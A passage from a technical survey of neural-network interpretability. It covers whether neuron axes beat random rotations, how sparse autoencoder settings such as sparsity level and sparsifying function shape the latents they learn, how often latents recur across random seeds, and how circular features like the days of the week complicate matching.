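Brown and colleagues asked whether the axes are the same, while Khosla and Williams asked whether they are more alike than a random rotation would make them. The answer to the first question can be no even if the answer to the second is yes. The result for untrained networks still counts against reading a high match as a product of training. Chance events early in the network also seem to matter. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of a trained network into a second one, froze them, and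 trained the rest from new random weights, the later neurons matched much better.

### Rotation controls on language models

The tests so far used image classifiers. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) applied the gradual rotation to the residual streams of 12 language models from six families. For each target, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, they found the single coordinate that tracked it best on one set of examples, then used that coordinate's correlation with the target on another set as the score. They repeated this after random rotations and averaged over layers.

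| Target | Average drop in correlation after full rotation | Cases where native axes did better |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of another language model | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings on made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct category words ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
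| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The native axes do better than random ones quite consistently, but not by much. Rotation lowered the average correlation between models only from 0.27 to 0.25. It also worsened predictions of human brain responses to sentences in all 12 models.

This qualifies McCann's claim that separately trained transformers differ by something close to a random rotation. Two copies of Pythia-160M with different seeds had a correlation of 0.30 on their native axes, and rotation lowered it about as much as it did for other pairs. Their coordinates therefore share something that a random rotation would erase, but the drop was small, so most of the difference between them could still be a rotation. In pairs of Pythia models of five sizes, the advantage of the native axes was indistinguishable from zero before training (0.003) and averaged 0.014 by the end,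 so most of the agreement between axes in these models comes from training.

de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best score. It beat the native axes for every model and every target, usually by a wide margin, so they call the native axes "partially canonical". A single rotation for all the linguistic targets did about as well as a separate one for each. That is less surprising than it sounds, since there were only 23 such targets and the streams have hundreds of dimensions. A rotation that had to serve thousands of features might do much worse.

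MLP neurons are a closer counterpart of conv5 than the residual stream is, because an elementwise function acts on them and none acts on the residual stream. One would expect rotation to reduce their interpretability more. There is some indirect evidence that their axes are useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. But the comparison is with SAE latents, so it doesn't show how much better neurons are than rotated axes.

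### What a score on neurons misses

The native axes of conv5 score higher than random axes with the same judge and the same information in the layer, so the difference is a fact about the network. But a layer's native score is only a lower bound on the best score that any rotation can achieve. An analyst who received the rotated AlexNet without knowing Q would find few concepts and might call the layer uninterpretable, although undoing the rotation would restore all the detectors.

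Ordinary training may produce networks like this. Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training. It was slightly more accurate than the standard network (50.5% against 50.0%) but had markedly fewer concept detectors. They suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training. If so, the network may still represent the missing concepts along directions that don't line up with single units, but we can't check this by counting single units that detect concepts.

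A single neuron can also mix several readable parts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) introduces a method that learns rotations of a neuron's weight vector to split it into components, each related to a coherent part of the model's vocabulary. Together, the components explain more of the neuron's range of activity.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for meaning spread across neurons in an early layer of ResNet50, another image classifier. They clustered the layer's activation vectors and used the clusters to define new directions. Each direction's score was the average visual similarity of the five images that activated it most, as measured by a separate neural network. The new directions scored higher than the layer's 256 neurons. Klindt and colleagues then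 split the neurons into a low-scoring half and a high-scoring half and looked for directions within each. The directions from the low-scoring half scored about as well as those from the high-scoring half, even though the neurons in it were harder to interpret individually.

A score based on five top images has the same weakness as the rows of pictures from 2013, and clustering favours directions whose top images resemble one another. Klindt and colleagues therefore also tested whether an automated judge could identify which of two images activates a direction more, including images with less extreme activations. The new directions still did better than the neurons. Unlike a rotation, clustering lets the analyst choose more directions than the layer has neurons. The scores hardly changed between 128, 256 and 512 directions, so the analyst cannot use them to determine how many directions the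 layer uses.

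## How a sparse autoencoder divides a layer, and the settings the analyst picks

If the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis. A sparse autoencoder avoids this limit because the analyst chooses how many latents it has, usually several times the number of dimensions, and training finds a direction for each. But the analyst has to assume that a few latents at a time are enough to rebuild any activation vector, and decide how many to allow.

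### From an activation vector to a code and back

An SAE turns an activation vector x into a code a, which lists one activation per latent, and then turns the code into a reconstruction x̂:

a = σ(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Va + c

This is the form in *Sparse but Wrong* by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), with simpler letters. The encoder subtracts a learned offset c, uses each row of W to compute a weighted sum for one latent, and adds that latent's bias from b. The sparsifying function σ then sets most of the results to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of V, by that latent's activation, sums the results and adds c back.

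The toy layer's first and third neurons span a plane in which the cat direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the car direction is (0.8, −0.6). Suppose an SAE for this plane has four latents, two along the neurons and two along the topics. Its encoder uses the same four directions as its weights, c is zero, and σ is ReLU. A text about both cats and cars, each at strength 5, produces x = (7, 1). The table compares two encoders that differ only in their biases.

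| | Neuron 1 (1, 0) | Neuron 3 (0, 1) | Cat (0.6, 0.8) | Car (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Biases of encoder A | −8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Code from encoder A | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Biases of encoder B | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Code from encoder B | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder turns the first code into 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (7, 1), and the second into 7 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (7, 1). Both codes use two latents and give a perfect reconstruction, but an analyst would read "cats and cars" from the first and a strong value on a mixed neuron from the second.

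This can happen in dictionaries of any size. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, every accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. Dictionaries that meet certain conditions allow only one code. Even when one code is best, the encoder may not find it, because finding the best sparse code is a hard search problem and an SAE replaces the search with a single matrix multiplication followed by σ. Nelson and colleagues suspect that this is too simple to find the solutions that slower, classical methods reach.

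### What training rewards

The original SAE design combines ReLU with an L1 penalty. Its training minimises the average, over many activation vectors, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the activations in a)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, and the analyst sets its weight λ. Training also holds every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations, without making the activations any sparser, as Dorrell (2026) explains in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*.

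For the text about cats and cars, the penalty is 10λ with the topic code and 8λ with the neuron code. For a text about cats alone, x = (3, 4), the penalty is 5λ with the cat latent and 7λ with the two neuron latents. Training uses the average penalty over all the texts, so which code it favours depends on how often they mention cats and cars together.

Without pressure towards sparsity, nothing would favour one set of latents over another. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows that a linear autoencoder with perpendicular latents has the same freedom to rotate as the linear layer described earlier. The function that removes this freedom is part of the network in an MLP layer, whereas in an SAE the analyst adds it.

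### Six choices before training

Analysts choose widely different settings, and each choice involves an assumption about the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries with 32 latents per dimension, trained on 500 million tokens, with an average of 80 to 320 latents active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) used four latents per dimension, 5 million tokens and 64 active latents.

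| Setting | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Site in the network | Each feature is readable from one vector at one place, not only from several layers together |
| Training data | The features occur in these texts, and no two of them always occur together |
| Dictionary size | The layer has about this many features, or fewer |
| Sparsity | About this many features are present at a time |
| Sparsifying function | The features have a particular geometric arrangement |
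| Random seed | Training reaches the same dictionary from any starting point |

The assumption about data matters because reconstruction alone can't separate features that always occur together. A dictionary also describes a network's activity on a particular collection of texts, so the choice of texts limits where it applies. Dorrell derived conditions that every optimal dictionary must satisfy. Real SAEs satisfied them on their own training data but increasingly violated them as the test data became less similar to it.

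Four sparsifying functions are in common use.

| Function | Which latents stay active | Assumption about how many features are present |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | Those with a positive result | Varies by token; a smaller total activation is better |
| TopK | The k largest for each token | The same number for every token |
| BatchTopK | The n × k largest across a batch of n tokens | Varies by token around a fixed average |
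| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold, one per latent | Varies by token; each feature has its own cutoff |

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) argues for TopK because an L1 penalty shrinks every activation towards zero, and because k directly sets the number of active latents. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies this limit across a batch of tokens during training, so some tokens can have more active latents than others, and uses a fixed activation threshold instead when the SAE is in use.

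### Too few or too many active latents

L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Researchers have mostly treated it as a free choice between simpler codes, which a lower L0 gives, and better reconstructions, which a higher L0 gives. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value and that setting it too high or too low changes what the latents mean.

The cat-and-car text shows the problem with a low limit on active latents. If only one latent may be active, the neuron 1 latent leaves a squared error of 1, while the cat latent and the car latent would each leave 25. The neuron 1 latent is therefore the best choice under this limit, even though its direction is a mixture of cat and car.

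Chanin and Garriga-Alonso work through a similar case with two perpendicular features of strength 1. The first occurs alone in 40% of inputs and together with the second in another 40%, and the remaining inputs contain neither. If only one latent can be active at a time, a pure dictionary, in which each latent matches one feature, has an average squared error of 0.4. Tilting the first latent into a 60:40 mixture of the two features reduces the error to 0.154. Using one latent for the first feature alone and another for the combination would reduce it to zero. They also prove that, for perpendicular features, the pure dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error whenever some inputs contain more features than the number of latents allowed to be active, so training moves away from it.

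Small experiments confirmed this. In one, five features were each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average, and the first feature tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. A second SAE started from the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8, and four of its latents absorbed part of the first feature. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlation negative, the latents absorbed a negative part of that feature instead. They suggest that a latent for French poetry could acquire a meaningless "minus Harry Potter" component in this way.

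A larger test used 50 features, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. At 18, many latents were correct and the rest were mixtures. The toy layer suggests why a high setting also does harm. If two latents are allowed to be active, the neuron pair rebuilds a text about cats as well as the cat latent does, and TopK does not penalize the pair. SAEs that started too high and moved down to 11 during training recovered the features, but those that started too low did not fully recover.

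Nobody knows the true number for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of mixing. If many latents absorb the same features, their directions become more alike, so the average absolute cosine similarity between latents should rise. In the 50-feature test, this average was lowest when L0 matched the true number. In SAEs on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near that point also best predicted labelled properties of text from a few latents. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which would mean many contain mixed latents.

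They acknowledge that this measure is better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding the right one, because it is sometimes nearly flat over a wide range. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely, so a single correct value may not exist. Even if one does, the network doesn't determine it until the analyst has chosen a dictionary size. When they gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features are present on average.

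### Each design suits a particular arrangement of concepts

The choice of σ affects how many latents are active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that it also determines which concepts a latent can isolate. A latent isolates a concept only if the region of activation space where the latent is active covers that concept and nothing else.

A ReLU latent is active when a weighted sum exceeds a cutoff, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the cutoff but keeps the boundary flat. Both designs therefore assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others. Under TopK, a latent must also be among the k largest, so its region depends on the rest of the dictionary. If the biases are zero, doubling the length of x doesn't change the ranking, so only its angle matters. TopK thus assumes that concepts lie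 at different angles. Because k is the same for every token, TopK also assumes that each concept takes up the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, with each cluster representing a concept. In two dimensions, a straight line could cut off the clusters far from the origin but not those near it. They used the F1 score to measure how well a single latent picked out a cluster. The score is 1 when the latent is active on every point in the cluster and on no others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a distant cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on a near one. TopK latents did only moderately well on both.

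In another test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space filled subspaces of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the larger clusters and explained over 80% of the variance in nearly all of them.

Hindupur and colleagues built SpaDE, an SAE whose latents respond to the distance between x and a learned point, to show that changing an SAE's assumptions changes which concepts it finds. It scored 1 on both the near and the distant cluster. On activations from an image model, its best latents matched ten object classes better than those of the other designs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes this as a choice between methods that treat concepts as directions and methods that treat them as points. But SpaDE is built on the assumption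 that distance separates the concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that it is best in general. Their tests also used mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a sentence can be about cats, in French and sarcastic at once.

Their results apply to single latents. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that several ReLU latents together can isolate a concept that no single latent can. Each latent excludes some of the surrounding points, and the concept is the region where all the latents are active. This works unless other data points lie inside the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains it. So an SAE that seems to lack a concept may represent it with a group of latents, which a test that scores latents one at a time will miss.

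To match the SAE's design to the concepts, an analyst would need to know beforehand how the concepts are arranged, which is part of what the SAE is supposed to reveal.

### Why reconstruction error can't settle the choice

One might hope to try many settings and keep the dictionary that rebuilds activations best. The usual measure is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − mean of x‖²

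The fraction of variance explained equals 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation. Researchers usually compare designs by plotting this fraction, or the raw reconstruction error, against L0.

If L0 is too low, the right dictionary loses this comparison. In the 50-feature test with an L0 of 5, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE by hand from the true features. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, whose latents mixed features.

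An SAE can miss most features even when L0 is set correctly. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were present at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only three of the 3,200 features.

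BatchTopK recovered every feature in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test, but its 50 features were perpendicular and the space had room for all of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expected TopK to behave much like BatchTopK, because the two differ only in how they share the budget across tokens. Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest this small difference can matter a great deal when features are tightly packed.

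In real models, explained variance can also be misleadingly high. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction often accounts for most of the variance in a middle layer, because of extreme activations such as outliers in the residual stream. If one direction holds 99.9% of the variance, an SAE can score 99.9% by reconstructing only that direction. Their SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the main direction.

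A TopK SAE can rebuild such a direction with one latent that points along it, or with several tilted latents whose sideways parts cancel. Both give the same error, but the tilted latents need larger total activations, so an L1 penalty discourages them. Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Among the 50 latents whose removal most harmed the model's predictions, the share with a counterpart in an SAE trained from another random seed rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active latents fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and the unexplained share of the variance outside the main direction stayed at 13.9% to one decimal place.

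## Training the same dictionary twice with different random seeds

The random seed sets the weights from which an SAE starts training. An analyst can have reasons to choose a larger dictionary or a smaller k, but has no reason to prefer one seed to another. If two runs differ only in their seed and produce different latents, the network can't explain the difference. Retraining with a new seed therefore directly tests whether the network determines its own decomposition.

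### Pairing the latents of two runs

Two runs can learn the same latents and store them in a different order, so latent 17 of one dictionary needn't correspond to latent 17 of the other. Researchers have to pair the latents before they can compare them. They usually do so by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose dictionaries A and B have three latents each, with these similarities:

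| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in A with the most similar latent in B. A1 and A2 both match B1, A3 matches B3, and B2 has no match. The average similarity is 0.75, and two of the three latents pass a cutoff of 0.7.

One-to-one matching allows B1 to be used only once. There are six ways to pair the two dictionaries, and the best has the highest total similarity. Pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 1.65. Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.40 = 1.90, the highest total, even though it separates A1 and B1, the most similar pair in the table. The average is now 0.63, and only one latent passes the cutoff. With thousands of latents, there are too many pairings to list, but the Hungarian algorithm,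 a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best one without listing them all.

For the same two dictionaries, the average similarity is 0.75 or 0.63, and the share of latents above the similarity cutoff is 67% or 33%.

### Fewer than half the latents came back

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between the two SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They called a latent shared if it had the same counterpart in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

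By this definition, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. Chance can't explain these matches, because if the directions were random, the best match among 32,768 candidates in Pythia's 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.15. Nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same percentage, so there were few conflicts like the one over B1.

After seven more runs, for nine in total, about 35% of the latents in any one dictionary still had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and the curve that fitted it best levelled off above zero. Nine runs are few for such an extrapolation, but there was no sign that a few more would produce a complete list of latents.

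On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%. The model and the dictionary size both changed here, so this figure doesn't separate their effects. Paulo and Belrose therefore also varied one setting at a time on the smaller models:

- Adding latents reduced the overlap.
- Raising k also reduced it.
- Training for longer increased it.
- On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

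Larger dictionaries do not agree more across seeds, which counts against the idea that SAEs approach a network's own list of features as they grow. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local optima, so different starting points lead to different solutions.

Many of the unshared latents, called orphans, are hard to interpret, and latents that recurred in more runs had higher detection scores on average. But some orphans scored well. One, described as "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865. Its counterpart in the other run, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to short strings of characters inside longer words and scored 0.56. An analyst who had trained only the second SAE might never have learned that the layer contains a direction for these citations. A high explanation score therefore doesn't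 show that another run would find the same latent.

### Reports of stable dictionaries

Earlier work had found more agreement. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Two ordinary SAEs with different seeds learned similar directions, as did two trained both to preserve the model's final output and to reproduce the activations of later layers. Two SAEs trained only to preserve the final output learned quite different directions.

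Paulo and Belrose note that earlier GPT-2 studies, including Braun and colleagues', found over 90% of latents in both runs, but used smaller dictionaries and ReLU instead of TopK. Braun and colleagues' dictionary was smaller only if we count just the latents that are ever active. It started with 46,080 latents, more than the 32,768 in the Pythia test, and about 26,000 were still live in the ordinary SAE they examined most closely. ReLU is a better explanation, because Paulo and Belrose saw it have the same effect in their own GPT-2 runs. Braun and colleagues also used nearest-neighbour matching on decoder directions alone, which is an easier test to pass than Paulo and Belrose's.

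Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the pessimism has gone too far. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and measured an average similarity of 0.80 after matching latents one-to-one. Like the 0.63 in the small example, this is an average, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the latents recurred. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1.0 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only 50% of the pairs would pass a cutoff of 0.7.

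| | Paulo and Belrose | Braun and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and site | Pythia-160M, MLP output | GPT-2 small, residual stream | Pythia-160M, residual stream |
| Design | TopK | ReLU with L1 | TopK |
| Latents | 32,768 | 46,080 (about 26,000 live) | 16,384 |
| Matching | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | Nearest neighbour, decoder | One-to-one, decoder |
| Result | 42% of latents shared | Similar directions | Average similarity 0.80 |

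The choice of measure explains only part of the gap. In one of Song and colleagues' comparisons, 13,640 of 16,383 pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so at most 83% could have passed a cutoff of 0.7. The true share may be well below 83%, but it could also be far above 42%. It could be lower still if the encoders also had to agree.

The settings probably account for much of the rest. Song and colleagues used half as many latents and a different site in the model. They also tried many settings for each SAE design and kept the ones with the highest agreement. Their 0.80 therefore shows what an analyst can reach by tuning for agreement. (Training length works against this explanation, since they used only 500 million tokens and longer training tends to increase the overlap.)

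The two papers report different results about which design is more stable. Song and colleagues got the highest agreement from TopK and BatchTopK and lower agreement from ReLU, partly because many of their ReLU latents were rarely active and matched poorly. So we can't safely call one design stable without naming the model, the site and the settings.

Agreement also depends on how often a latent is active. In Song and colleagues' TopK runs, the average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents, which were active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most common. Song and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data in which some groups of features were more common than others. The common groups got a disproportionate share of the SAE's latents, leaving too few for the rare ones. This is a problem for anyone who wants a complete list of features to check for something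 like deception, because two runs are least likely to agree on properties that seldom appear in the training text.

Song and colleagues give practical reasons for prioritizing agreement between runs. If each run produces new latents, researchers have to explain them again, and nobody can replicate a finding about a particular latent. Methods that change a model's behaviour by switching a latent on or off also rely on the latent being stable. Some people see a dictionary as merely a useful decomposition, and Song and colleagues reply that it is more useful if its parts stay the same.

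They also checked whether similar directions have similar meanings. A language model rated how closely the explanations of paired latents matched, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and the least similar averaged 1.7. Each average covers only 20 pairs, but the trend supports using the similarity between directions as a proxy for similarity in meaning.

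### Methods that make runs agree

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. In an ordinary SAE, a direction can point anywhere, including places where the network never produces an activation. There are far too many activation vectors to average over, so Fel and colleagues group them into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres instead. In the relaxed version, a direction may deviate slightly from such an average.

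On DINOv2, an image model, the average matched similarity across four runs was 0.54 for TopK, 0.71 for ReLU with an L1 penalty, and 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. The archetypal SAE reconstructed about as well as TopK, explaining 89.3% of the variance compared with 89.5%.

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report that in a companion study they traced this gain to the runs' shared starting point. They are proposing a rival method, so they have an interest in this explanation, but the pseudocode that Fel and colleagues published makes it plausible. In it, latent 1 starts at the first cluster centre, latent 2 at the second, and so on, whatever the seed. If two runs use the same centres, they start with the same dictionary and may stay near it. A fairer test would compute new centres for each run.

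A similar problem affects Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Paulo and Belrose learned from its makers that all of its SAEs started from the same seed. They warn that another team's success in matching latents between Gemma Scope's layers probably depends on the shared seed.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-70M and, like Paulo and Belrose, counted a latent as shared only if the encoder and decoder agreed on the match. Without the penalty, the runs shared fewer than 2% of their live latents, far below the 42% on Pythia-160M, even though the Pythia-70M dictionary was smaller. With the penalty, they shared about 35%.

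Most of the dictionary's latents died in the process, leaving only 1,699 live at k = 40. The 35% that were shared therefore amount to about 600 latents, compared with at most about 330 before, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly works by making the dictionary smaller, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size to check. The surviving latents seemed more useful. Adding one to the model's activations changed the output in the expected way in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%, though this counts only latents that received a valid explanation, and 115 of the 300 sampled did not.

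Aligned training ties each latent's encoder direction e to its decoder direction d. Suppose an activation vector consists of d alone at strength 4, so x = 4d. Ignoring biases, the latent should respond with 4, which requires e · 4d = 4 and therefore e · d = 1. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, and Brzozowski and Chung found that in existing SAEs the product is close to 1 for many latents and close to 0 for many others. Latents with a higher product also tended to have closer matches in a second dictionary (a correlation of 0.65). They therefore compute e from a freely trained vector z in a way that always satisfies the condition:

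e = z + [(1 − z · d) ÷ ‖d‖²] × d

Multiplying both sides by d gives z · d + 1 − z · d = 1. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents, dictionaries trained this way were more alike than ordinary ones throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung plot this as nearest-neighbour similarity, which several copies of one latent can inflate. The method also left almost no dead latents, so the agreement here doesn't come from shrinking the dictionary.

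Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) blame the encoder in *Beyond SAEs*. O'Neill and colleagues had shown in 2024 that the code an SAE computes in a single step is worse than one optimized for each input. Choi and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data by freezing trained dictionaries and searching for a better code for each input. With 3,072 latents, the search raised TopK's correlation between recovered and true activations from 0.86 to 0.95. With 12,288 latents, it didn't help TopK, which had learned a poor dictionary.

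Their method, consistent sparse dictionary learning, therefore runs this search throughout training. For each activation vector, it searches for the code that minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. The penalty shrinks activations, so the method then recalculates the strengths of the chosen latents without it. It then updates the dictionary, adding a penalty on latents that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

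Across two image models and two language models, dictionaries trained with different seeds had an average matched similarity of 0.84. This was 17.6% higher than the average of six SAE designs but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The activations of matched latents had a correlation of 0.78, which was 13.3% higher than the best SAE design's. The search makes training slower, and Choi and colleagues haven't tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

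One of their control experiments shows that an agreement score can rise while the dictionary gets worse. When they removed the penalty on similar latents, agreement on the image model CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were near-copies of others, compared with one when the penalty was in place.

### From agreement to fact

An analyst can get perfect agreement between seeds by fixing the decoder directions to the neuron axes and training only the encoder. Every seed then gives the same dictionary, but in the toy layer its first latent still responds to both cats and cars.

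In a less artificial case, Fel and colleagues found that the most stable method on DINOv2 was convex NMF, an older technique that also builds its directions from averages of the data, with an agreement of 0.93. They also tested whether each method could separate known objects in images that combined four objects. Convex NMF was the least accurate of twelve methods on DINOv2, at 76%, while the far less stable TopK reached 81%. Archetypal SAEs did best, at about 95%, so their constraint seems to help with this task, whatever explains their stability.

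Setting the wrong limit on active latents can also make runs with different seeds agree. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's two-feature example, every run that reached the lowest possible error would learn the same two latents, and neither would represent the second feature alone. The result would depend on both the network and the limit.

Agreement across seeds is still evidence that training has recovered the true dictionary. In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, where that dictionary was known, agreement and recovery had a correlation of 0.90. However, they built those activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, which is what all these methods assume. The correlation could be weaker in a real network, where nobody knows whether the assumption holds, and they acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish recovery.

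If the network and the data determine a dictionary, every run that finds the best solution must find that dictionary, so agreement between runs is necessary for calling the dictionary a fact about the network. But an orphan latent may still match a real feature. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 80 latents for 800 artificial features, each run had to leave out most of the features, and average agreement was 0.60. If two runs leave out different features, every latent may be accurate even though the seed determines which features each dictionary includes.

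Having too many latents also lowers agreement. With 160 latents for 80 features, each run recovered the true features almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs agreed with each other at only 0.77. The spare latents had no features to represent, and they pointed in different directions in each run. Two runs may also cover the same plane with different pairs of latents, in which case no latent has a close match.

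Many latents do not reappear when the seed changes. If a latent appears with every seed, the seed is not its source. The latent may still depend on the training data, dictionary size, sparsity or sparsifying function, because these were the same in every run.

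## Features that fill a plane or a curve rather than one direction

Two SAEs can have few latents in common and still describe the same part of activation space. The days of the week, for example, run in a cycle, so they don't fit the linear representation hypothesis, under which each property has one direction. A network could place them around a circle, which lies in a plane, and two SAEs could cover that plane with different latents.

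Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such a circle in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They grouped an SAE's latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. One group put the seven days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for months and for years of the 20th century. Experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two larger models, indicate that these models use similar circles for arithmetic with days and months.

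### Two dictionaries for one circle

Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with Monday at 0 degrees and Tuesday at about 51. SAE activations can't be negative, so two perpendicular latents would cover only a quarter of the circle. Dictionary A covers all of it with four latents, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Another run might learn dictionary B, which has the same four latents turned by 45 degrees.

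| Day | Code in dictionary A | Code in dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday (0°) | 1.00 on the 0° latent | 0.71 on 45°, 0.71 on 315° |
| Tuesday (51°) | 0.62 on 0°, 0.78 on 90° | 0.99 on 45°, 0.11 on 135° |
| Wednesday (103°) | 0.97 on 90°, 0.22 on 180° | 0.53 on 45°, 0.85 on 135° |
| Thursday (154°) | 0.43 on 90°, 0.90 on 180° | 0.94 on 135°, 0.33 on 225° |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all seven days perfectly with at most two active latents per day. An L1 penalty also hardly separates them, since the average total activation over the week is 1.27 in A and 1.28 in B. But A's 0° latent is active on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, and no latent in B is active on exactly those three days. B's 45° latent, for example, is active from Monday to Wednesday.

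Each latent in A has a similarity of 0.71 with its nearest counterparts in B, which only just passes the usual cutoff of 0.7. The mismatch can be worse in more dimensions. Six latents can cover a three-dimensional space by pointing both ways along three perpendicular axes, and a latent on the diagonal between three of them has a similarity of only 0.58 with each. The mismatch is harder to detect with more latents. If each run put 16 evenly spaced latents around the circle, every latent would have a counterpart in the other run with a similarity of at least 0.98. The runs would seem to agree, even though those directions are no more special than any others on the circle.

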